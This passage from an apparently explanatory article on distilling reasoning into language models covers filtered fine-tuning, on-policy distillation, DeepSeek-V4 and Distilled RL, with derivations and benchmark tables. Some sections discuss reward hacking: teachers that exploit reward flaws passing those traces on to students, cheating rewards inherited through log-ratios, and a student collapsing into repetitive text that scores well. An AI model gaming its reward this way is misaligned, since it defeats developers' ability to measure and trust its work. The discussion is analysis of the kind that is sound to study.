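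| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter student beat the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored 9.3%. It did much worse on graduate-level science (33.8% against 49.9%) and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (16.9% against 32.9%). The student evidently learned from the traces how to work through competition mathematics, but didn't gain a large model's knowledge.

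A student's performance depends heavily on the model it starts from. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student came within two points of Dev2's 74.0% on AIME. Dev3 learned from the same examples as the student but started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, and it reached 78.1%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored slightly lower on AIME than the Qwen student, despite being more than twice its size.

### Distillation against direct RL

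DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could match distillation through its own RL. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Zero, scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model built on the same base scored 72.6%. The distilled model also led by 17 points on LiveCodeBench and 7 points on GPQA Diamond.

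DeepSeek's researchers conclude that distillation works better than RL for small models and takes less compute, but that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and larger RL runs. The comparison is fair for a developer who already has a teacher, but it leaves out the compute needed to make one. Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000. The comparison also shows little about what RL could add after distillation, which DeepSeek expected to help substantially but left to others to explore. Some developers have since combined the two. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Phi-4-reasoning, which was fine-tuned on curated traces, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which adds RL with outcome rewards.

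Later work found that far fewer examples can be enough. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from R1, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. They got similar results with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which updated fewer than 5% of the parameters. Since LoRA tends to be poor at teaching new facts, they suggest that the student mostly learned a way of working through problems. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't directly test what a base model can learn.

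### Filtered imitation as reinforcement learning

Zelikman and colleagues described STaR's filter as an approximation to RL. A short derivation shows what changes when another model writes the responses. Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes response $y$ to question $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter keeps the response and 0 if it doesn't. The kept responses then follow the distribution

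$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[R(x,y)]$$

which is how Chen and colleagues write filtered distillation. $Z(x)$ is the share of the teacher's responses that pass. Suppose the teacher solves the school problem by halving and tripling 60% of the time, solves it with an equation 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Then $Z$ is 0.8, and the two methods make up 75% and 25% of the kept responses.

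Fine-tuning moves the student $\pi_\theta$ in the direction that raises the log-probability of the kept responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The expectation on the right is the policy gradient, except that the responses come from $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\theta$. If teacher and student are the same model, the two updates point in the same direction for each question. The factor $1/Z(x)$ gives extra weight to questions that the teacher often fails. It applies when the developer keeps the same number of responses for every question, and disappears if the developer samples the same number for every question and keeps all the successful ones.

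The match is exact only for the first update, because after that the student has changed and the dataset has not. STaR restores the match by sampling new data from the improved model after each round. With a fixed dataset, the student can at best reproduce the teacher's filtered distribution, whereas RL can keep raising the success rate.

When the teacher is a different model, the same expectation can still be rewritten over the student's own responses:

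$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]$$

*GFT* (2026) uses this step, called importance sampling, to treat supervised fine-tuning as a special case of RL. The student is trained as if by RL with a reward of $R$ multiplied by $\mu/\pi_\theta$. If the teacher uses the equation 20% of the time and the student would use it once in 10,000 attempts, a correct solution that uses it gets a weight of 2,000. The student would almost never produce such a solution in ordinary RL, but a quarter of the distillation examples contain one. This plausibly explains why distillation did so much better than direct RL on the 32-billion-parameter model. The ratio also gives the largest weights to the text least like the student's own.

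Another way to see the connection is through the student's expected reward $J(\theta)$. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the inequality $u \geq 1 + \log u$ to the ratio $u = \pi_\theta/\mu$, which gives

$$J(\theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\, \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \text{constant}$$

Fine-tuning on kept responses therefore raises a lower bound on the reward the student would earn. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), summarising work by Qin and Springenberg, notes that the bound is tight when the two models match and loosens as they diverge. At $u = 1$ both sides of the inequality equal 1. At $u = 0.1$ the left side is 0.1 and the right side is about −1.3, so the bound gives almost no information about the actual reward.

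The teacher's rewards influence a student trained this way, even though the student never receives them, because they shaped the reasoning it learns from. DeepSeek rewarded Dev2 for keeping to one language, so its students learned from traces that this reward had influenced. An auditor who looked only at the student's training run would find no reward function to inspect. The filter then selects which of the teacher's traces the student trains on. If it checks only the final answer, it keeps faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly, just as a reward for the answer reinforces such reasoning. If a teacher has learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, and the filter has the same flaw, the traces that exploit it enter the student's dataset as good examples.

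### What the filter throws away

GRPO lowers the probability of failed responses, but filtered distillation omits them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that omitting them makes training stable, because the log-probability of a good response cannot rise above zero, while that of a bad one can fall without limit.

Failed traces still contain useful information. In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 78,000 correct traces from an open dataset, then trained it on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem. This second stage raised the probability of the correct trace and, with less weight, lowered that of the incorrect one. It increased the average score on five benchmarks from 45.8% to 49.5%. DeepSeek's student, trained from the same model on about 800,000 examples, scored 48.6% on the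 same benchmarks. The gain required careful tuning, because a poorly chosen learning rate made the probability of the correct traces collapse too.

### What the student learns from a trace

Li and colleagues tested which parts of a trace matter by altering traces before training. They took 4,618 correct mathematics responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, made many altered versions of the set, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. Some versions changed the content of the steps, for example by replacing digits at random or removing words like "wait". Others changed the structure by shuffling, deleting or inserting whole steps.

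| Traces used for training | AIME 2024 | Average of four mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| All reflective keywords removed | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 36.7 | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 56.1 |
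| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| Steps inserted, at the highest rate | 10.0 | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7 as the starting model's average, but its four scores average 54.2.)

Li and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The claim about structure is well supported. Shuffling every step removed most of the gain from training, and deleting or inserting steps left the student worse than before training. The claim about content is too strong. Training on correct traces raised the average score by about 12 points, but using traces with wrong answers reduced that gain by roughly a quarter, and randomising 70% of the digits reduced it by over a third. These differences are noisy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and removing 20% of the keywords appeared to do more harm than removing 50%.

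The student's tolerance for errors also depends on what it already knows. The starting model solved 84.8% of MATH-500, so it didn't need to learn arithmetic from the traces. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also contain many pages of sound reasoning by a capable teacher.

When Li and colleagues deleted steps from the reasoning traces, they left the worked solution after each trace intact. Training on the solutions alone, though they were correct and fully explained, lowered the student's average score. The student benefited from material that a textbook would leave out, such as dead ends, checks and changes of approach. Copying the style of this material wasn't enough, however. After training on traces with 67% of the steps deleted, the student used reflective keywords 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as many tokens, yet its average score was slightly lower.

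Experiments on small models trained from scratch separate the effect of the trace from that of prior knowledge more cleanly. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on synthetic school problems with up to 15 operations, varying only the trace that came with each problem. A program can check every step of a trace for these problems.

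A model trained on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of new problems within the training range, mostly short ones. Its accuracy fell to 20% at 15 operations and to 16–17% at 20 to 23 operations, hardly better than the roughly 15% it would score by always answering zero. A model trained on correct traces scored 98.8% at 15 operations and 58.0% at 23.

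Light shuffling of the traces reduced accuracy surprisingly little. With 10% shuffling, accuracy on problems with 23 operations was 60.1%, even though none of the model's own traces passed the checker. With 30% shuffling, it fell to 27.8%. A student can evidently benefit from traces that are useless as explanations, but badly damaged traces stop helping on problems longer than those in training.

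The result also depends on the task. In maze-planning experiments, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that a model trained on traces swapped between mazes solved 95.4% of one set of test mazes, while a model trained on the correct traces solved 62.1%.

Later RL may undo the damage from fine-tuning a student on corrupted reasoning traces. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) argues that it does, based on 361 fine-tuning configurations that varied the correctness of the trace and of the answer separately.

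### Teachers rewarded for teaching

DeepSeek's RL rewarded the teacher for solving problems, which is a different skill from writing traces that help a student. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025), a paper from the Japanese company Sakana AI, describes teachers trained to write helpful traces. These teachers receive both the question and the solution and only have to write an explanation that connects them, so they don't need to be able to solve the problem.

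The reward comes from a student model and has two parts:

$$r = r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda\, r^{\text{KL}}$$

To compute $r^{\text{SS}}$, the software gives the student the question and the explanation, then measures how much probability the student assigns to the tokens of the correct solution. It combines the average log-probability with that of the least likely token, so that a high average can't mask one very improbable step. $r^{\text{SS}}$ alone would be easy to exploit. For the school problem, an explanation that only stated "1,251" would make the solution very likely without teaching the student anything.

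The second part, $r^{\text{KL}}$, penalises this. For each token of the explanation, it compares the teacher's probabilities, given the solution, with the student's, given only the question and the explanation so far. The student would give "1,251" a very low probability at the start, so the penalty would be large. The penalty for "One third of the school is 834 ÷ 2" would be small, because that step follows from the question. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts.

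Unlike a right-or-wrong reward, this score distinguishes between explanations from the start of training, so the teacher can learn without first succeeding by chance. Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 problems. They compared students trained on its explanations with students trained on processed traces from R1, a model nearly a hundred times larger.

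A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 17,000 examples from the small teacher averaged 49.5% on three benchmarks, against 46.6% with R1's traces. For 32-billion-parameter students, the averages were 73.2% and 71.5%. The advantage was larger with only 1,000 examples, at 71.4% against 65.6%. Some of these margins could be due to chance, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on that test. A safer conclusion is that a small teacher given the solutions can match a much larger one that had to find them.

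Like STaR's hinted traces, these explanations start from a known answer but reach the student as if they were attempts at an unsolved problem.

### Text the student would not have written

During fine-tuning, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues from its own text. A small error early in a trace can lead to a context that no training example covers, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't measure what the student does there.

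Long traces make this problem hard to avoid. If the student has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of writing something the teacher practically never would, it has a 41% chance of doing so at least once in 5,355 tokens, the average length of a trace in DeepSeek's set. If the chance per token is 1 in 1,000, that rises to over 99%. Many departures from what the teacher would write are harmless, and traces with checks and corrections show the student how to recover from some mistakes. But the mistakes in those traces are the teacher's, and a model of 671 billion parameters will rarely make the multiplication errors that a student of 1.5 billion might make. The filter also removes the traces in which the teacher failed to recover.

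Some results fit this account. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen-2.5-1.5B on 690 filtered R1 solutions to MATH problems, and its accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.4%. Their more successful logic-puzzle solutions came from an RL-trained version of the student's own starting model. This method, which they call re-distillation, also worked on two other datasets and with a Llama model. Familiar text may be easier to learn from, but the RL-trained teacher had also trained on the same task, so its solutions were probably better suited to it.

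Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, tried to separate the source of the reasoning from the source of the answer by training a generator to write reasoning traces in the style of the Qwen family. The generator was given coding answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 and wrote new reasoning for them. A Qwen student trained on these traces scored 59.5% on the programming benchmark MBPP+, against 52.4% for a student trained on Fable 5's own traces with the same answers. On HumanEval+, another programming benchmark, the scores were 68.3% and 64.6%.

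This is weak evidence, because Wang ran each condition once and promotes a data service based on the method. In the run with Fable 5's own traces, the HumanEval+ score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% between two checkpoints before recovering, so a final lead of under four points means little. Students trained on both reasoning and answers from Qwen3.8-Max, a strong model from the student's own family, did far worse on both benchmarks, so a familiar style alone can't be enough for good results.

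Even a perfectly chosen dataset has this limitation, because the teacher's text stays the same while the student begins to make different mistakes as training goes on.

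## Distillation in which the teacher grades the student's own writing

In on-policy distillation, the student writes new text at each training step instead of learning from a fixed dataset. The teacher only assigns a probability to each token of the student's response, and the update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Training therefore corrects the student's current mistakes in the contexts where it makes them.

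### How the teacher scores a token

The student writes a response to a question, and the software runs the teacher once over the finished text. Each token then earns the score

$$a_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The update treats this score as the token's advantage and otherwise works as in RL.

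Suppose the student has begun the school problem with "834". It gives a probability of 0.6 to a multiplication sign, 0.3 to a division sign and 0.1 to some third token. The teacher gives them 0.01, 0.95 and 0.04. If the student writes the multiplication sign, the score is log(0.01/0.6), about −4.1. If it writes the division sign, the score is about +1.2. The average score, weighted by how often the student would write each token, is −2.2. With its sign reversed, this average is the reverse KL divergence:

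$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and training tries to lower its sum over the whole response.

Reverse KL averages over the student's text. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text lowers the forward KL, which averages over the teacher's text. If a teacher solves the problem by halving and tripling 75% of the time and with an equation 25% of the time, and a student always halves and triples, the reverse KL is log(1/0.75), about 0.29. The forward KL is infinite, because the student never uses the equation. Reverse KL therefore lets a student settle on one of the teacher's methods, and gives no direct push towards a method the student never tries.

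Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from an American AI company, shows the teacher's scores for a real mistake. The student was asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treated the problem as plain arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the first tokens of the phrases that led to the mistake. The final answer was wrong but got no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it. Similarly, a student that has already written "834 × 2/3 =" would get only a small penalty for writing "556".

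The post compares RL to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. It compares off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade every move the novice makes.

| Method | Who writes the text | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's traces | Teacher | Every token |
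| RL with a right-or-wrong reward | Student | One score per response |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token |

The method needs no answer key and can score unfinished responses. But it needs the teacher's token probabilities, so a chat service that returns only text can't serve as the teacher. In Thinking Machines' version, each token gets credit only for its own score, not for the scores of later tokens. The company found that including later scores didn't help, but leaving them out matters for some of the failures described below.

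### Costs and scores

Thinking Machines built on a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 report. The Qwen team had taken a model trained by off-policy distillation and continued in two ways:

| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher using a tenth of the GPU hours, but only a developer who already has a good teacher can get this result.

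In its own test, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with another model's responses, and the model reached 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70% by more fine-tuning would, where the higher figure includes the compute for generating the teacher's text for fine-tuning. The comparison is an extrapolation, since nobody ran the fine-tuning on the estimated 2 million prompts it would need.

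Another experiment compares the compute needed to find a strategy with the compute needed to learn one already found. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, while RL had needed 70, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less compute overall. Training a copy on 5,120 responses to a single prompt also brought it close to the teacher's score. The company interprets these results as showing that most of the compute in RL goes to finding a strategy. The re-distillation results of Chen and colleagues are consistent with this.

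The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of chat data and internal company documents raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then brought the IF-Eval score back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

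### The reward inside a teacher's probabilities

A student trained this way may never receive a reward, yet if RL produced the teacher, the student is in effect training on the teacher's reward. The argument starts from RL with a KL penalty, which looks for the policy $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[R(y)] - b\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is a whole response, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

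$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives $R(y) = b\log p^*(y) - b\log p_{\text{ref}}(y) + b\log Z$. When this is substituted for the reward, the terms in $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the whole expression becomes

$$b \log Z - b\, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best policy is $p^*$ itself. If RL has produced this optimum, anyone with the teacher and its reference model can recover the reward up to a constant:

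$$R(y) = b \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

For example, suppose the reference model answers the school problem correctly with probability 0.2. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $b$ is 0.5. The weight of the correct answer grows from 0.2 to 0.2 × e², about 1.48, and the total weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.8. Dividing by the sum of these weights gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.65. Its log-ratio is log(0.65/0.2), about 1.18, while each wrong answer has a log-ratio of log(0.35/0.8), about −0.82. These log-ratios differ by 2, which is 1/$b$, so multiplying the difference by $b$ gives back the difference in reward, 1.

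The second form of the objective contains $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which on-policy distillation from $p^*$ minimises, so distilling this ideal teacher is the same problem as repeating its RL. If the reward gave 1 to some kind of cheating, that flaw would carry over to the student, because the teacher's log-ratio would be as high for cheating as for honest success. The formula also fits the sharpening view of RL, because $p^*$ only reweights the reference model's responses and gives zero probability to any response that had zero before.

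Training doesn't bring real teachers to the exact optimum. DeepSeek used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which at the optimum would make the log-ratios of right and wrong answers differ by 1,000. No training run gets near that. DeepSeek also kept replacing the reference model. In practice, the log-ratio reflects what RL changed in the model, which may differ from the reward the designers wrote.

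If the ratio points toward the reward, a student could follow it further than the teacher went. Doubling the log-ratio in the example is equivalent to halving $b$ and raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.93. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, cite earlier work in which students beat their teachers this way, but in their own tests, these students scored below the teacher on all four model pairs. They point out that scaling the ratio also scales the noise from estimating it on one sampled token, even when the student is already close to the teacher. They instead extend the change that RL made to the model's internal activations, which they compute directly without sampling. Students trained with this method approached or exceeded their teachers.

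### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine many models into one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Their post-training has two stages.

In the first, DeepSeek trains a separate expert for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, multi-step tool use, or instruction following. It starts each expert with supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain, then uses GRPO with rewards designed for that domain. DeepSeek also trains different experts for short and long reasoning by varying the length penalty. When no rule can check the answer, the model judges responses against a written rubric, and RL trains it to write and judge at the same time.

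In the second stage, more than ten of these experts teach a single student, which minimises

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is expert $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student learns from the expert that suits the task, for example the mathematics expert on a mathematics problem. This stage replaced one in which DeepSeek had trained a single model by RL on mixed tasks. DeepSeek's researchers say that distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed RL or with merging the experts' parameters directly.

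DeepSeek also changed how the teacher scores a token. In the school example, the sampled score is −4.1, +1.2 or −0.9, depending on which token the student writes, and averages −2.2. Such noise often made training unstable, so DeepSeek computes the exact divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing the probabilities of all these tokens for every teacher would take too much memory, so the software keeps each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

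An audit of this last stage alone would miss the rewards that shaped V4, because they were applied across the experts' separate training runs. The same problem arises with off-policy distillation.

How the experts were trained also affects what the student learns. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained experts from Qwen3.5-9B by fine-tuning or by RL, and chose pairs with similar scores. On MobileWorld, a set of tasks in phone apps, the starting model succeeded 17.7% of the time, the fine-tuned expert 22.8% and the RL expert 23.4%. The fine-tuned expert's student reached 19.9%, less than half its teacher's gain. The RL expert's student reached 24.2%, slightly above its teacher.

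The RL experts had stayed closer to the starting parameters, which may have made them easier to imitate. RL teachers also produced the better student in geometry and in locating items on a screen, but by less than a point. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the MobileWorld gap is 15 of 351 attempts and Huang and colleagues picked each student's best checkpoint by its test score.

### Distilled RL

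Plain on-policy distillation pulls the student towards the teacher whether or not the response was correct. One way to account for correctness is to run GRPO with the teacher as the reference model in the KL penalty. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-aware Knowledge Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, argue that this penalty can compete with the reward because it ignores the advantage. They instead put the teacher's probabilities into the ratio that GRPO clips. When a response succeeds, tokens that the teacher favours can then gain more probability before the ratio is clipped. Compared with GRPO, this raised the average scores of two students by 6.6 and 2.6 points.

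Distilled RL, the July 2026 algorithm by Wang and colleagues, goes further and lets the teacher decide how the credit for a success is divided among its tokens. It keeps GRPO's objective, but drops the KL penalty and multiplies the advantage at each token by a weight $c_{i,t}$. In the notation used earlier for GRPO, a token then contributes

$$\min\big(w_{i,t}\,c_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,c_{i,t}A_i\big)$$

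The weight $c_{i,t}$ comes from the teacher's probability for the token. The software computes it in three steps:

1. It divides the teacher's probability for the token by the probability the student gave it when writing, and clips this ratio so that no single token dominates.
2. It divides each clipped ratio by the geometric mean of all the clipped ratios in the response.
3. If the response has a negative advantage, it discards the result and sets the weight to 1.

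Suppose a correct response has three tokens, with ratios of 2, 0.5 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.5, so the weights are 4, 1 and 0.25. If this was the only success among four rollouts, its advantage of 1.73 becomes 6.9, 1.73 and 0.43 for the three tokens.

Step 2 is necessary because the student tends to write tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the teacher does. Without it, most ratios would be below 1, and successes would get too little weight relative to failures. Normalising keeps the teacher from raising the geometric mean of the weights, but the update adds the weights up, and their ordinary average in the example is 1.75. A response on which the teacher's ratios vary widely therefore still gets a larger update, although Wang and colleagues argue that normalising keeps the teacher from amplifying the response as a whole.

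Without step 3, a weight above 1 in a failed response would increase the penalty on tokens the teacher rates highly, which is the opposite of the intended effect. Leaving out this step lowered the score by 6.4 points with one student and 8.8 with another, while leaving out the normalisation lowered it by 1.2 and 1.5.

The teacher in the main experiments was Qwen3-8B after further RL. These are the average scores on ten mathematics benchmarks:

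| Student | Before | On-policy distillation | RL | Both losses added | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9 | 45.2 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

Distilled RL has the best average in each row, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. The paper also claims that the student acquires knowledge RL could not have taught it, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the demonstration, the teacher was the student with its probabilities made sharper or flatter, and the student's own probabilities changed in the same way. This shows that the weights can transmit a property of the teacher's distribution, but that teacher had no knowledge that the student lacked. Like GRPO, Distilled RL learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, however good the teacher is.

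### When the student stops improving

Several papers from 2026 report that on-policy distillation works quickly and then stalls. In Wang and colleagues' training curves, the distilled students improved fast, levelled off and sometimes got worse, while models trained with RL started more slowly but continued to improve. Using eight rollouts per question instead of one made little difference.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, tested whether a successful run gives the student new abilities. The student was R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and its two teachers were versions of that model trained further with RL. With one teacher, the student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. But whenever the trained student solved a problem that the original hadn't solved in 256 attempts, either the original solved it within 1,024 attempts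 or a manual check found the trained student's solution invalid. This is the sharpening pattern again, and the choice of teachers may explain it, since RL may not have taken them far beyond the small model they started from.

A stronger teacher does not reliably produce a better student. In Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved substantially under RL-trained teachers of their own size. They learned little from larger teachers, even though those teachers scored higher on benchmarks. The successful teachers made many of their largest corrections at the start of sentences and at points where the student was managing its reasoning, such as deciding to check a step. The larger teachers corrected more of the technical content, including digits. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the updates from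 the larger teacher's strongest corrections also cancelled each other out more, while the updates from the successful teacher were about three times as well aligned with one another.

Wang and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a similar teacher has little to add and a very different one gives noisy guidance. They argue that plain on-policy distillation therefore works mainly within one model family. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from a teacher in a different family, Qwen3, distillation ended 1.6 points behind RL. When the student was Qwen3-4B, from the teacher's own family, distillation ended 1.4 points behind. These gaps are so close that the final scores hardly show that mismatch hurts. The better evidence is that the mismatched student's performance tended to decline later in training.

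### Collapse into repetition

Cui and colleagues describe a run that looks very much like reward hacking, although Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns the student's behaviour a high probability. The teacher was Qwen3-4B and the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, but by the end 99.4% of the student's responses hit the 8,192-token limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in 2.1% of its own responses and showed no severe repetition. The student's accuracy on AIME rose from 0.2% to only 5.4%.

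The cause was visible before training, in how the teacher scored the original student's responses. When Cui and colleagues ranked these responses by the teacher's average score, the top tenth included the longest and most repetitive ones, and almost none of the responses in that tenth were correct. The teacher from their successful run tended to give higher scores to correct responses and to shorter ones.

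The claim that reverse KL is unhackable holds at the exact optimum. If the divergence were zero everywhere, the student would be a copy of the teacher, which rarely loops. During training, however, averaging the loss over tokens can make a looping response score better than a sensible one. Once a sentence has repeated several times, both models probably predict that it will repeat again, so each further token adds close to zero loss. Suppose a student's loss totals 20 on the tokens that start a loop and zero on the rest of an 8,000-token response. Its average loss is 0.0025 per token. A sensible 1,000-token response with the same total loss averages 0.02 per token, which is eight times worse.

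Hong and colleagues traced a related failure. Their student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, usually gave its answer early, and the teacher's corrections pushed it to keep reasoning. At a fixed set of points where the student could either answer or continue, its probability of answering fell from 0.74 to 0.07 in 100 steps, well below the teacher's 0.30. But the student couldn't sustain long reasoning. By step 100, it reached the answer in only 8% of attempts when it continued, whereas the teacher continued to a correct answer from the same points 60% of the time. As the student's text became incoherent, the teacher's predictions became less certain, and the student learned to match those less certain predictions. Its loss fell while its accuracy on mathematics got worse. A score based only on each token's immediate match with the teacher doesn't measure whether the student can reason successfully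 from that token onward.

Both teams reduced the damage by preparing the student better. Cui and colleagues found that ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised the average score on four benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, while starting from a fine-tuned student raised it to 16.4%. Hong and colleagues first trained students on the teacher's own solutions, which is off-policy distillation. After enough of this, on-policy distillation produced higher pass@k, for up to 32 attempts, than the same amount of further off-policy training. Off-policy distillation can introduce behaviour the student would not have tried, which on-policy distillation can then refine.

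### After the experts are merged

The evidence on merging experts is mixed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, used RL to train experts from Qwen3-8B on different sets of mathematics problems, then distilled them back into the original model. Students with a single teacher reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier benchmarks, which the paper counts as within the training distribution. On harder competition problems, these students scored 8.6 points below the original model, and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Students with several teachers lost 11.2 points, while models trained with mixed RL on the same tasks lost 15.7, which lends some support to DeepSeek's choice of distillation.

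The size of these losses depends partly on how the paper sorts its benchmarks. It counts a benchmark as within the distribution only if all three RL teachers kept at least 97% of the starting model's score, so any benchmark on which a teacher lost more than 3% falls into the other group. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. It used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, which is better than the student on the hard problems too, and the student still lost 3.0 points on those problems.

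The merged students also failed to combine the experts' skills, scoring 18% to 24% below the better teacher on tasks that need two skills at once. One student improved on all its separate tests of coding and of long documents, but not on coding problems with very long inputs. Broader training data and a more capable teacher together removed the losses on hard mathematics, which suggests that the student mainly keeps the skills its training prompts exercise.

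## What the reward signals measure and how they are gamed

Reinforcement learning and distillation both push a model towards text that scores well, and no score measures exactly what the developer wants. A program can check that the answer to the school problem is 1,251, but not that the reasoning behind it was sound. These are the main signals in use and their weak points:

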